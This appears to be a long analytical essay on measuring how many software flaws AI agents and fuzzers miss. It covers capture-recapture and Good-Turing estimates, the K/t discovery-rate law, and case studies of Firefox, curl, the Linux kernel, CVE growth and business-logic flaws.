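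Even without memorisation, a collection of known flaws leaves out the flaws nobody has found yet, which are the ones a tester most wants to know about. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes a test in which other models had three attempts at each of six bugs linked to Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found three of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none, although it reported 21 candidates. No benchmark could have included these bugs before Mythos Preview found them, and GPT-5.5's recall would have looked better without them. Six bugs are too few for a percentage, but the same bias affects every collection of known flaws.

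### Two testers and their overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake with a method called capture-recapture, which also works for software flaws. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and count how many are marked. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

Let N be the unknown number of flaws in a program. Tester A finds n₁ of them, tester B finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists. B's recall on the whole program is n₂ / N. B's recall on the flaws that A found is m / n₁, which anyone with both lists can calculate. If B is no better or worse at finding A's flaws than at finding the others, the two are about equal:

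n₂ / N = m / n₁

Solving for N gives:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose tester A finds 80 flaws in Letterbox, tester B finds 60, and 40 are on both lists. B found half of A's flaws, so B's 60 should be about half of all the flaws, and the estimated total, N, is 80 × 60 / 40 = 120. Together the testers found 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 different flaws, so they missed about 20.

The estimate depends heavily on m, so somebody has to decide carefully which findings describe the same flaw. If the harness fails to match 10 of the 40 shared findings, m drops to 30 and the estimate rises from 120 to 160.

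A more serious problem is the assumption that B finds A's flaws no more easily than other flaws. Suppose Letterbox also contains 30 flaws that neither tester can recognise, perhaps because both testers only read code and these flaws come from how clinics set up the program. The lists and the estimate stay the same, but the true number of unseen flaws is now 50.

The estimate can be wrong even if both testers are able to find every flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each tester independently has a 90% chance of finding an easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. On average, each finds 45 easy flaws and 5 hard ones. Both find 40.5 of the easy flaws and 0.5 of the hard ones, so their lists share 41. The formula gives a total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 flaws. Together the testers have found 59, so they would conclude that about 2 are left, when the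 true number is 41.

| Case | A finds | B finds | On both lists | Estimated unseen | Truly unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap is pure chance | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 more flaws that neither can see | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Half easy, half hard | 50 | 50 | 41 | 2 | 41 |

The formula can also give too high an estimate. A fuzzer and a code reader might each find 40 flaws but share only 2, because the fuzzer is good at finding crashes and the code reader at finding missing checks. The formula would then estimate 800 flaws in total, which is probably far too many. But two AI agents are more likely to have similar strengths than different ones, so an estimate from two agents is best treated as a minimum.

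### Blind spots that models share

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) provides data to check how much models resemble each other. The researchers work for AISLE, which sells an AI vulnerability finder, and they collected 95 public flaws that AISLE's system had found in eight projects, including OpenSSL and curl. Ten small, cheap models then searched for these flaws, making four passes each. The models received the files to examine, typically about 900 lines in total, so they didn't have to find the right place in a large program. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%). The weakest, Mistral Small 4, found 38 with a summary of how the code fits together and 36 without it.

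With the summary, all ten models missed the same 11 flaws. If their misses had been independent, the expected number missed by all ten would be 95 times the product of their miss rates, or about 0.03. All ten also found the same 21 flaws, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. The models tended to find the same flaws easy and the same flaws hard, as in the last row of the table.

Much of this pattern was related to programming language. Of the 11 flaws that every model missed, 9 were in C, while 18 of the 21 that every model found were in JavaScript or PHP. An AI system had already found all 95 flaws, so even this set excludes flaws that are hard for every current system.

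An experiment by Galea Curmi and Wilde on a real program shows that capture-recapture can underestimate the remaining flaws when both samples come from the same model. GLM-5.3 confirmed about 121 vulnerabilities in each of two runs and 160 in total, so about 82 appeared in both. The formula gives at most 121 × 121 / 82, or about 179 vulnerabilities, which would leave about 19 unfound. But other models in the same study found 105 that GLM-5.3 had missed. The overlap between two runs of the same model measures its consistency, and is little help in estimating how many flaws it can't find.

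Adding a second model helps, though sometimes not by much. In the tests by Simecek and colleagues, one pass from each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four passes of GPT-5.6 luna. A different approach can help more. Revelio's agent found 175 vulnerabilities in the 100 CyberGym codebases, including 122 that none of three other agents, among them Claude Code and Codex, reported. Comparing only those three agents with each other would have given no sign of most of the 122.

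The seven systems in the AI Cyber Challenge also had weaknesses in common. All seven failed to solve two flaws in curl that required working backwards through several steps of encryption or encoding. In PDFBox, a library for PDF files, one flaw that caused a hang was so easy to trigger that it kept stopping the fuzzers before they reached deeper flaws. Some systems also treated different hangs as duplicates because they looked alike from outside. Zhang, Park and colleagues note that no team tried temporarily patching the shallow flaw to get past it.

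### Findings that turn up only once

When a single tester searches the same program many times, repeated findings help indicate how much it has left to find. If nearly every new report describes a flaw already on the list, the tester has found almost everything it can. If many flaws have come up only once, further searches will probably find more.

A tester can use the Good-Turing estimator to estimate the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw. Alan Turing developed it with I. J. Good while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Suppose the tester has n reports, including repeats. If any one of them had arrived last, it would have been new only if no other report described the same flaw. The share of reports that meet this condition is f₁ / n, where f₁ is the number of flaws reported exactly once, and the estimator uses this share as the chance that the next report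 will be new.

For example, an agent's repeated searches of Letterbox might produce 200 reports of 90 different flaws, 30 of which appeared only once. The chance that the next report describes a new flaw is about 30 / 200, or 15%. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) cites a proof that the mean squared error of this estimate is below 1/n for n reports, so with 200 reports the typical error is less than about 7 percentage points.

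Böhme applied these ideas to fuzzing by treating it like a search for species. Each input is a specimen, and a species can be any behaviour the tester chooses to distinguish, such as a path through the program. The tester can then estimate the residual risk even when the fuzzer has found no errors. Suppose a fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs without a crash, and 50 paths have come up exactly once. The chance that the next input takes a new path is about 50 in 10 million, or 1 in 200,000. If the tester counts a crash as a new species, a first crash can't be more likely than a new species of any kind. The estimate is therefore an upper bound on the risk that the next input exposes an error (*Assurances in Software Testing*, 2018).

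This bound is less reassuring than it sounds because it applies only to the next input from the same fuzzer, and an attacker can choose inputs differently. An attacker with the same fuzzer could also run another 10 million inputs and expect to find up to about 50 new paths. The estimator also doesn't give the number of remaining flaws. A 1% chance that the next report reveals a new flaw could come from one flaw that appears in 1 of every 100 reports, or from 1,000 flaws that each appear in 1 of every 100,000.

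The chance of finding a new flaw also changes when somebody fixes a known one. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) describes a fuzzer that produced 127 crash reports for TVM, a compiler for AI models. Only four defects caused them, and one of the four caused 82. The next report would almost certainly have been a repeat. But once the developers fix the dominant defect, inputs that used to stop there can go further and may reach flaws that the fuzzer had never triggered, so the tester has to start counting again.

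AI agents fit the method less well than fuzzers do, because their reports depend on the prompt and on which files the harness ranks first. The harness can also accidentally ruin the estimate by giving the agent a list of flaws that have already been found. The agent will then avoid them, nearly every flaw will be reported only once, and the estimated chance of finding a new flaw will be close to 100%. The same happens if the harness deletes duplicates without counting them.

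### How often finders collide

The chance that two people independently find the same flaw also affects how much a defender gains by fixing one. A fix probably removes a flaw that some attacker has or will soon have if such overlap is common, but if it is rare, most fixes will not affect the flaws an attacker holds privately.

For years, the evidence suggested that two parties rarely found the same flaw independently. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate of 5.7% a year from a RAND report by Ablon and Bogart (2017) on privately held zero-days. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a flaw during a 90-day disclosure period is about 1.4%. Herr, Schneier and Morris also estimated rediscovery in a 2017 technical report for Harvard's Belfer Center. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), an economic study, still cites that report. Both estimates were made when people, rather than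 AI, searched for flaws.

Linux kernel maintainers began receiving many duplicate security reports in 2026. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle these reports, wrote in *Significant raise of reports* (2026) that the list had received two or three a week about two years earlier and now received five to ten a day, most of them correct. He said duplicates, which had never happened before, were arriving daily from people using the same or "(possibly slightly) different tools". In May, Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", as Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* reports. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), several researchers find the same bug, "often on the same day". The kernel project now requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly,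 according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Duplicates also occur outside Linux. Lbath and colleagues mention three parties who reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks.

None of these accounts gives a rate comparable to RAND's 5.7%. Calculating one would require knowing how many flaws each finder held and for how long, and many finders never tell anyone. The chance that someone else finds a flaw also depends on how many people are searching. If each of 100 other searchers has an independent 1% chance of finding a particular flaw within 90 days, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will, even though any two of them would rarely find the same flaw.

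The duplicates mainly showed which flaws the spring's tools could find, not that the kernel was running out of flaws. In capture-recapture, a large overlap means that few flaws are left, but these finders were using the same tools, so their lists would have overlapped heavily anyway. In October, OpenAI's agents found 948 exploitable flaws in the same kernel. Some of these may have been in code added since the spring, but it's unlikely that most were. The duplicates also suggest that a defender who uses a popular model removes many of the flaws that an attacker with the same model would find, but fewer of those that an attacker with a better model would find.

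### What testers could publish

Companies that report precision could also make recall easier to check. The simplest way would be to publish a table showing how many times each flaw was found and by which models, along with the number of runs. Outsiders could then calculate the Good-Turing estimate and the overlap between models. Each flaw could be listed under a meaningless label until its fix is released, so the table would not reveal it.

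Planted flaws would be more convincing if someone other than the tester wrote them, and if the tester published the list of missed flaws along with the score. The planted set should include flaws that don't cause a crash, and the tester should report what an ordinary fuzzer finds in the same set. For known flaws, testers should separate those published before the model's training cutoff from those published after. They should also say whether the model was given the relevant files or had to find them. The harness should record which code no model read, so that readers don't mistake a lack of findings there for evidence that the code has no flaws.

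The most useful check compares the tester's reports with the flaws that other people find in the same version over the next year. On the day of the test, the tester could publish a cryptographic hash of each confidential report. A hash is a short code that reveals nothing practical about a detailed report but lets anyone confirm later that the report has not changed. When outsiders find a flaw that the tester had already reported, the tester can release the matching report to prove it. If outsiders find 20 flaws in Letterbox 2.1 and the agent had reported 14 of them, its recall on the outsiders' flaws is 70%. This is the m / n₁ calculation above, with the outsiders as the first tester, and it works best when they use different tools from the agent.

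## Whether repeated testing runs out of flaws to find

An agent that runs all year keeps removing flaws from a program, so its finds should eventually become rarer. How soon depends on how many flaws the program had to begin with. In 2014, Schneier asked in an essay on zero-days whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful, and Dan Geer asked in a keynote at the Black Hat conference whether they are sparse or dense. If Letterbox has 10 exploitable flaws, fixing one removes a tenth of them, but if it has 10,000, fixing one makes almost no difference, and an attacker will mostly hold flaws that the defender hasn't found.

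Whether a program's flaws are sparse or dense depends on how many there are, how hard they are to find, and how fast the tester searches. Suppose Letterbox has 10,000 flaws and each would take a tester a million years to find, on average. The tester would find about one per century, so the flaws are effectively sparse. A model that searches 10,000 times as fast would find about 100 in its first year in the same code, so for that model the flaws are dense.

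### Why finds become rarer

In 1999, Robert Brady, Ross Anderson and Robin Ball worked out how quickly failures should become rarer in a program whose makers fix each flaw as soon as testing reveals it. Give each flaw a rate λ, the number of times per day that testing would trigger it. The chance that the flaw has escaped notice after t days is e^(−λt), so it still adds λe^(−λt) to the expected number of failures per day. Adding up all the flaws gives:

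failure rate after t days = Σ λe^(−λt) ≈ K / t

By day t, the easy flaws, which have a high λ, are almost certainly gone. The very hard ones remain but hardly ever cause a failure. Most failures therefore come from flaws that take about as long to find as the testing has lasted. If the program has roughly as many flaws that take 10 to 100 days to find as flaws that take 100 to 1,000 days, and so on for each tenfold range, the total failure rate is about K/t, where K is a constant.

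With 23 flaws in each of these tenfold ranges, K is about 10. After 10 days of testing, new flaws turn up at a rate of one per day. After 100 days the rate is one every 10 days, and after 1,000 days it is one every 100 days. Testing for ten times as long always yields another 23 flaws.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the exponential cost of vulnerability discovery*, described the same slowdown in terms of the number of machines needed. Twice as many machines can find the same flaws in half the time, because they share the work. But finding each additional flaw in the same time may require doubling the number of machines. If one machine finds 10 flaws in a day, finding an eleventh that day would take 2 machines, a twelfth 4, and a twentieth 1,024.

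Some testers slow down faster than others. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) describes the rate of discovery as a power law, C / t^α, where C is roughly the initial rate and a higher α means that flaws get harder to find more quickly. With α = 1, this is the K/t law. In experiments, simple fuzzers had an α between 2 and 4. The people who submitted reports to a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, had an α of about 0.4 as a group.

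The difference is very large over a long period. In the table, each tester is finding 10 flaws per day at the end of the first day, and the columns show how many flaws it finds after that.

| Tester | α | By day 10 | By day 100 | By day 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fuzzer | 2 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| K/t law | 1 | 23 | 46 | 69 |
| Bounty hunters as a group | 0.4 | 50 | 247 | 1,035 |

The fuzzer has found nearly everything it ever will by day 10, but that is little indication of how many flaws the program has. The bounty hunters probably keep finding flaws for longer because they search in different ways and new people keep joining. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* points out that the supply of flaws can't be infinite, so the bounty hunters' rate of discovery must eventually fall too, though that could take many years. AI testing may slow down more like the fuzzer if it relies on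 one agent with a fixed prompt, and more like the bounty hunters if thousands of people use different models and prompts.

### What a stronger model changes

Under the K/t law, a faster tester causes a temporary surge in discoveries. Suppose people have tested Letterbox for ten years and K is 10 when time is measured in years, so they now find about one new flaw a year. They switch to a model that finds every remaining flaw 100 times as fast. The rate jumps to 100 a year but halves within about five weeks. The model finds 24 flaws in the first year, 6 in the second and 4 in the third. Without it, the testers would have found one flaw in the first year.

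By assumption, Letterbox still has 23 flaws in each harder range, and the next model that is 100 times as fast would set off another surge of discoveries. Someone might conclude that the program was full of flaws or nearly clean, depending on whether they saw only the first month of testing or only the next two years.

In Böhme and Falk's terms, a model that allows 100 times as many attempts on the same budget is equivalent to 100 times as many machines. That is fewer than seven doublings, so if each additional flaw requires doubling the machines, the model would add fewer than seven flaws per day of searching. A model would help much more by finding a new set of flaws that the old method would practically never have reached than by only making attempts cheaper.

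*Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) suggests that combining language models with fuzzing finds more vulnerabilities than spending a similar amount on fuzzing alone. Large-scale fuzzing cost about $3,264. GONDAR, a system that combines the two, cost between $2,429 and $3,051 with the most capable models and found more than three times as many vulnerabilities. The large fuzzing run already cost 33 times as much as a small one, which is only about five doublings, so catching up through more fuzzing would have been very expensive.

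### What happened before AI agents

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla examined vulnerability records for mature software and found no clear sign that the flaws were running out. In *Milk or wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter found a decline in OpenBSD, whose developers had audited it for years. They separated flaws that were in the code at the start from flaws that arrived with later versions, which matters because a program's total can stay level if developers add new flaws as quickly as they remove old ones. The original flaws became rarer, but slowly, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years after the study began.

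The decline also did not mean that OpenBSD was nearly free of flaws. The faulty comparison that Provos added in November 1998 remained in the system while the counts fell. The audits had removed many of the flaws that auditors could find at the time, the kind of depletion the K/t law predicts. That depletion lasts unless someone develops a better method of finding flaws.

### Firefox

Mozilla began using a better method in early 2026. In 2025 it had fixed an average of 21.5 Firefox vulnerabilities a month, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). The monthly number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March, then to 423 in April. The April total was about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

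The first AI campaign, with Claude Opus 4.6, led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, including 14 for flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro's *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) gives a figure of 5.1 reports per accepted vulnerability, which means about 112 reports in all. The search with Claude Mythos Preview then led to the 271 fixes in Firefox 150, although the first campaign had just removed some of the flaws that were easier to find.

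Firefox was plainly not close to running out of flaws before this. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, which means ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Two of the flaws it disclosed were 15 and 20 years old, so fuzzers, staff and outside researchers had all missed them for years.

The ratings somewhat overstate the immediate danger. Mozilla rates a flaw as high when it causes dangerous symptoms, such as using memory that the program has already released, and usually doesn't build an exploit to check whether the flaw can be exploited.

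A stronger model should produce a jump like April's whether flaws are sparse or dense. The months that follow are more informative, but only if the amount of searching and fixing stays the same. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla said the team had been working "around the clock" since February. If those people return to other work, the count will fall even if plenty of flaws remain. In July, Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) reported hundreds of vulnerabilities found and fixed, but it didn't separate April from the months after it.

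Schneier, who in 2014 thought vulnerabilities were probably plentiful, nonetheless agreed with Mozilla in April. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), he writes that the technology favours defenders if they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. His claim is weaker than Mozilla's because it doesn't require anyone to find the last flaw.

### curl

Stenberg proposed two signs that a project is approaching zero bugs. If tools can find nearly everything, the flaws they report should soon all be recent, because the old ones will be gone. The number of bugfixes should also fall quickly. In April 2026, Stenberg saw neither sign in curl's records.

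The first test is a good one, but the graph he used would be slow to show a change. It plots the average and median age of all the vulnerabilities curl has ever had. Suppose a project has had 180 vulnerabilities with an average age of 8 years when found. If the next 20 were all brand new, the overall average would still be 7.2 years. Plotting the ages of each year's finds separately would show a change sooner.

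By autumn, the result of the second test had moved further from zero. curl 8.22.0 contained 302 bugfixes from 70 days of work, or about four a day. In November, Stenberg counted a little over 200 in slightly more than three weeks, or about nine a day. The earlier rate may be lower partly because that period included at least part of July, when the maintainers took a month off from vulnerability reports.

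The number of vulnerabilities has risen too. The project had confirmed 81 in 2026 by November. According to Stenberg, its bug bounty led to 87 in almost seven years, from April 2019 to January 2026. He says every one of the hundreds of reports curl received in the previous few months involved AI to some extent.

Curl's releases show that a test can find few vulnerabilities even when many remain. In early May, Mythos Preview found a single vulnerability in curl. Within weeks, a community effort found 18 more, which the project fixed in one release, a record at the time. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, one of them had been in the code since March 2001. The maintainers fixed 9 more in version 8.22.0, and Stenberg announced 22 for version 8.23.0 in October.

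Serious flaws are much rarer. The project rated four of the 18 as medium severity and 14 as low. One of the 22 in October was of high severity, and curl had published only two others at that level since 2021. In November, Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. curl may therefore have few serious flaws left but many trivial ones. Stenberg says the curl library's options and protocols can be combined in an almost infinite number of ways, and AI models will keep trying them. But the high-severity flaw turned up after months of heavy searching, so the serious ones had not run out either.

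Finding one flaw also tends to lead researchers to others. Stenberg writes that as soon as curl announces new vulnerabilities, many researchers give them to their models and search for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. The K/t law assumes that testers find each flaw independently, so it doesn't describe these bursts well. After a quiet month, reports may rise again when somebody finds the first example of a new kind of mistake.

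A fall in curl's vulnerability count would not necessarily mean fewer flaws. In October, Stenberg saw "no end" to the reports and did not expect them to decrease for several months. The project has since been raising its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, partly to save the maintainers' time. It now treats some problems as ordinary bugs when it would have counted them as vulnerabilities in spring. The number of high-severity flaws would be a better measure, but there are too few to show a trend.

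### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is much larger than curl, and people looking for flaws have not searched it evenly. Netdev's *llms and the kernel security process*, the description of a conference talk, says the networking code was receiving most of the flood of AI-generated reports. If reports about networking become rarer, the people looking for flaws may move to other parts of the kernel, and the total could rise again. LWN also reported in spring that the kernel's security team had to bring in more maintainers, which can increase the number of flaws fixed without any change in the number that exist.

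Kernel developers have been fairly optimistic. In May, Torvalds described the flaws AI was finding as "short-term pain" with long-term benefits, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel*. Lbath and colleagues cite LWN's October report on the 2026 maintainers summit as one source for the expectation that the surge will end once people have searched all the existing code.

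Torvalds said in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which means the backlog of reported flaws was shrinking. This is weaker evidence about undiscovered flaws, because a backlog shrinks whenever maintainers speed up or finders lose interest. OpenAI's 948 exploitable flaws had appeared only a few weeks earlier, which suggests that there were still more to find.

The kernel is also changing faster. Torvalds estimated in May that the last two releases had about 20% more commits (individual changes to the code) than releases in previous years. A count of flaws in new and old code together could therefore keep rising even if the old code had fewer flaws left.

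### The public catalogue

The number of CVE records more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, with most of the growth late in the year. LWN reported a record of 6,243 new CVE numbers in March. Lbath and colleagues reported 16,949 for October, almost four times January's 4,302. Every class of vulnerability increased, though six organisations that issue records, including GitHub, Oracle and Microsoft, accounted for two thirds of the growth.

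Most of this increase probably comes from more people searching. Records that name a finder credited 10,326 different people or organisations from January to October, up from 3,987 in the same period a year earlier. The number of finders grew 2.6-fold and the number of these records 2.1-fold, so the average finder was credited on slightly fewer records. A simple explanation is that beginners tend to find fewer flaws, and 70% of the credits went to people whom no earlier record had named. The drop could also be an early sign that flaws are getting harder to find, but that explanation is less simple.

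Companies searching their own code contributed even more. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, after growing at most 1.3-fold a year since 2019, while third-party records rose 1.6-fold. The vendors always had access to their code, and Lbath and colleagues take the rise as a sign that code owners have gained most from AI discovery so far. The evidence is indirect, because only 2,290 records in 2026, less than 3% of the total, name an AI system as the finder, though most records don't name any tool.

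The share of new vulnerability records rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. That share should be falling if the easiest and most dangerous flaws were running out. Lbath and colleagues checked whether it rose only because different organisations were issuing records. With the issuers held to those of 2025, the share still rose, to 57%. A change in how severely issuers rate flaws could still explain some of the rise.

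Old flaws have not become rarer either. From July to October, finders reported severe flaws that were at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Lbath and colleagues measured this separately for the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases. Most of the increase followed the overall rise in records, but old flaws' share of the dated records also grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. Stenberg's age test would show the opposite in software that was nearly free of flaws.

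The age figures cover most kernel records but only 2 to 3% of the others, so they may not apply to software in general. Lbath and colleagues conclude that the code they could date shows no sign so far of running out of flaws. That conclusion is sound, but we would expect the same result in the first months of a surge even if flaws were sparse, because a new method first finds many old flaws that have accumulated over decades.

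Some practitioners expect the surge to end soon. Lbath and colleagues describe a scenario in which this happens to the records that credit an AI system. The number of these records grew 8.8-fold a year up to September 2026. In the scenario, growth slows until the number peaks, and the number then halves every 10 to 24 months. They base the decline on what happened after fuzzing and code audits were introduced. At the slower rate, the number would fall to a quarter of its peak in four years.

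### Finite flaws and shared causes

Mozilla claims that it can eventually find every flaw in Firefox. A program has a finite number of flaws, but that number could be very large, so the claim also depends on two other points. Mozilla says that people designed Firefox in separate modules so that they could reason about whether each one is correct, which limits how complicated a flaw can be. It also says that Mythos Preview matches the best human researchers, and that it has found no category or complexity of flaw that people can find and the model can't. If both points are right, there are no much harder flaws that only a stronger model could find, and cheap searches can eventually find them all.

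In support, Mozilla reports that it has not yet seen a flaw that an elite researcher couldn't have found. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Mozilla judged each flaw after the model had explained it, and understanding an explanation is much easier than finding the flaw. The comparison also leaves out flaws that neither people nor models can find. A person could in principle have found the 20-year-old flaw, but nobody had reported it.

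Mozilla's footnote makes the argument conditional on people still being able to understand the code. If they can't, flaws could become more complicated at least as quickly as models get better at finding them, because the code would no longer have the modular design that was supposed to limit how difficult flaws could be.

Gaynor says people have often been wrong about how many flaws remain undiscovered. They tend to assume they will keep finding flaws at the same rate, until a new technique makes that assumption useless. He remembers this happening when fuzzers began using information about which code an input had reached, and almost any program that read complicated files turned out to have many vulnerabilities. He describes AI as the latest such technique, one that can also produce working exploits.

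He objects to fixing flaws one at a time when many have the same cause, but he doesn't argue that flaws are infinite or that finding them is pointless. He once helped a team with an old program of a few hundred thousand lines. Every database query in it was vulnerable to SQL injection, a flaw that lets text typed by a user act as a command to the database. Instead of checking each query, the team wrote one function that handled queries safely, moved all of them to it and automatically rejected any new code that bypassed it. This removed thousands of vulnerabilities within a week or two.

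That program had many flaws, but only a few causes produced them. Fixing one of its several thousand queries would have achieved almost nothing, while fixing the way the program made queries removed the whole group. A large number of findings may therefore be less discouraging than it looks if most of them share a few causes, so a tester should report the number of causes as well as the number of flaws.

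Gaynor thinks a team with hundreds of urgent reports will stay overwhelmed if it never makes time to redesign its software, although he accepts that individual fixes may take a little longer at first. He also concedes that redesign can't completely solve some kinds of flaws. By his count, it can completely solve six of the ten most common causes of known attacks in 2025, including the top three. Testers may still have to deal with the other four one flaw at a time, although better tools could make those flaws less frequent.

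### The pattern that would decide it

A fair test would keep everything constant except the fixes. The same model would search the same program every three months with the same budget, and the count would include only severe flaws in code that existed at the start. Suppose the first search finds 200. If flaws are sparse, each search might find half of what is left. If they are very dense, the fixes hardly affect the next search. The middle column follows the K/t law, assuming that the program had already undergone three months of equally intensive testing.

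| Quarter | Sparse | K/t law | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 117 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 83 | 200 |
| 4 | 25 | 64 | 200 |
| All of the second year | 23 | 170 | 800 |

After two quarters, random variation could easily hide the difference between the sparse column and the K/t law, but the difference should be clear during the second year. A company that stopped after the second search because the count had fallen by almost half might leave hundreds of findable flaws.

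Even the sparse pattern would apply only to the model tested, so the next test is to give the same program to a stronger model. If each new model finds fewer severe flaws in the old code than the previous model did when it was new, Mozilla is probably right that the supply is running out. If every new model finds another large batch, flaws are dense for practical purposes, and Gaynor's approach becomes more valuable.

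OpenAI could run a good version of this test by searching the same part of the kernel again after maintainers have installed the fixes, first with the same model and later with its successor. Mozilla could do the same with the code of Firefox 150, and would only need to publish the cost of each search and the age of each flaw along with the count. The closest comparison so far is Mozilla's own pair of searches, which found 22 flaws and then 271. They were not a controlled test, but the count would not have jumped that much if the flaws had nearly run out.

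## Which kinds of flaw automated testing misses

Repeated testing removes only the flaws that the tester can recognise. Some flaws escape because the program shows no sign of an error. Others appear only under rare timing conditions or arise from the interaction between two systems. A tester may also miss a flaw because it cannot see the faulty part, because it mistakes a bad design for a good one, or because someone hid the flaw on purpose. AI agents have made far more progress on some of these problems than on others.

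### Nothing signals an error

When Letterbox shows a patient a stranger's letter, the program runs normally, and the result is wrong only because it breaks the clinic's rule. Testers call this broken access control. It is a type of business-logic flaw, in which a program breaks a rule its owner had in mind. If Letterbox sold paper copies and accepted an order for minus three, it would reduce the patient's bill without reporting an error.

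*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) contrasts SQL injection with flaws that depend on what a program is meant to do. SQL injection is wrong in every program, so one rule can detect it everywhere. But a page that shows an invoice to any logged-in user is wrong only if invoices are private. The same code would be correct in a program where colleagues share invoices.

These flaws can do serious harm. In November 2025, one of them exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 conference submissions on OpenReview, a platform for reviewing scientific papers. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

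In two studies, older automated tools missed logic and access-control flaws. Doupé, Cova and Vigna tested eleven web scanners in 2010 and found that they missed many classes of flaw entirely, including logic flaws. In 2026, Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source web applications and ran CodeQL and Semgrep, two programs that search source code for predefined patterns. Neither found any of the 30. Semgrep produced 6,398 reports, but only 66 pointed to the right file or page.

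An agent using the open-weight model MiniMax-2.5 found 3 of the 30 flaws when asked only to audit each application. It used an average of 59 of its 200 available steps, and it ended 24 of the 30 runs by declaring the audit finished. The median application had 220 routes, the addresses at which it accepts requests, so the agent probably never looked at most of them.

ABSENTIA, the researchers' harness, first lists the routes. For each route, the same model then works out what the code should guarantee and what request would break that guarantee. ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws. Most of the improvement came from checking the routes one by one, since a version that did this without working out the guarantees found 18.

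The harness also produces an average of 77 reports per application, which is a lot for maintainers to read. A second AI model confirmed 51% of a sample, and a human reviewer who checked some of the same reports confirmed 42% of them. If either rate holds for the remaining reports, the average application contains dozens of weaknesses besides the published one, although several reports may describe the same mistake.

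Agents do worse when they have to break a rule in a running program. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 132 real business-logic flaws, with 20 minutes and $5 for each attempt. An attempt succeeded only if the agent broke the rule. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 23% of its attempts. Together, the six agents solved 63 of the flaws, leaving 69 unsolved.

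By contrast, Claude Code with GLM-5.3 reproduces 84.5% of the flaws in CyberGym, according to *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026). CyberGym's main task is easier because the agent gets a description of the flaw, and a crash can confirm that it succeeded.

One of the 132 flaws came from Graylog, a program for managing logs. Ordinary users may create access tokens, which other programs use like passwords, but only for their own accounts. The flawed version checked whether the user could create tokens but not whose account the token was for, so a user could create one with the administrator's rights. Graylog returned the same success response as it would for a permitted request.

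Yang and colleagues read all 1,353 failed attempts to find out what went wrong. In 35% of them, the agent failed to identify which users should be barred from which actions. For example, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in Gitea, a program for hosting code, but did not identify the rule that a read-only collaborator must not obtain an unpublished release. Reporting the four defects did not count as a success because only the chosen flaw counted. In another 24%, the agent mismanaged its own test. One agent kept trying invented order numbers in a shop program when it needed to create a real order.

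The researchers had removed product names so that agents couldn't recognise published flaws. When they restored the names for 20 of the flaws, success rose from 21% to 41%. Some of the increase came from agents remembering old advisories, but some came from ordinary knowledge of how a product works, which also helps in real use. The 23% figure may therefore be too low for famous open-source software and about right for a company's private program.

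More time and money helped little. Yang and colleagues chose ten flaws that no agent had solved, raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50, and added two newer models. Only 8 of 160 attempts succeeded, 5 of them within the original limits. GPT-6 Astra might have done better, but its provider's safeguards blocked all 20 of its attempts.

A better harness might help more. MiniMax M2.5, apparently the same model that found 19 of 30 flaws with ABSENTIA, solved fewer than 8% of the 132 tasks even with the source code. The tasks differ, since ABSENTIA only had to describe a flaw and could submit dozens of reports. But the agents tested by Yang and colleagues also lacked a list of routes to work through.

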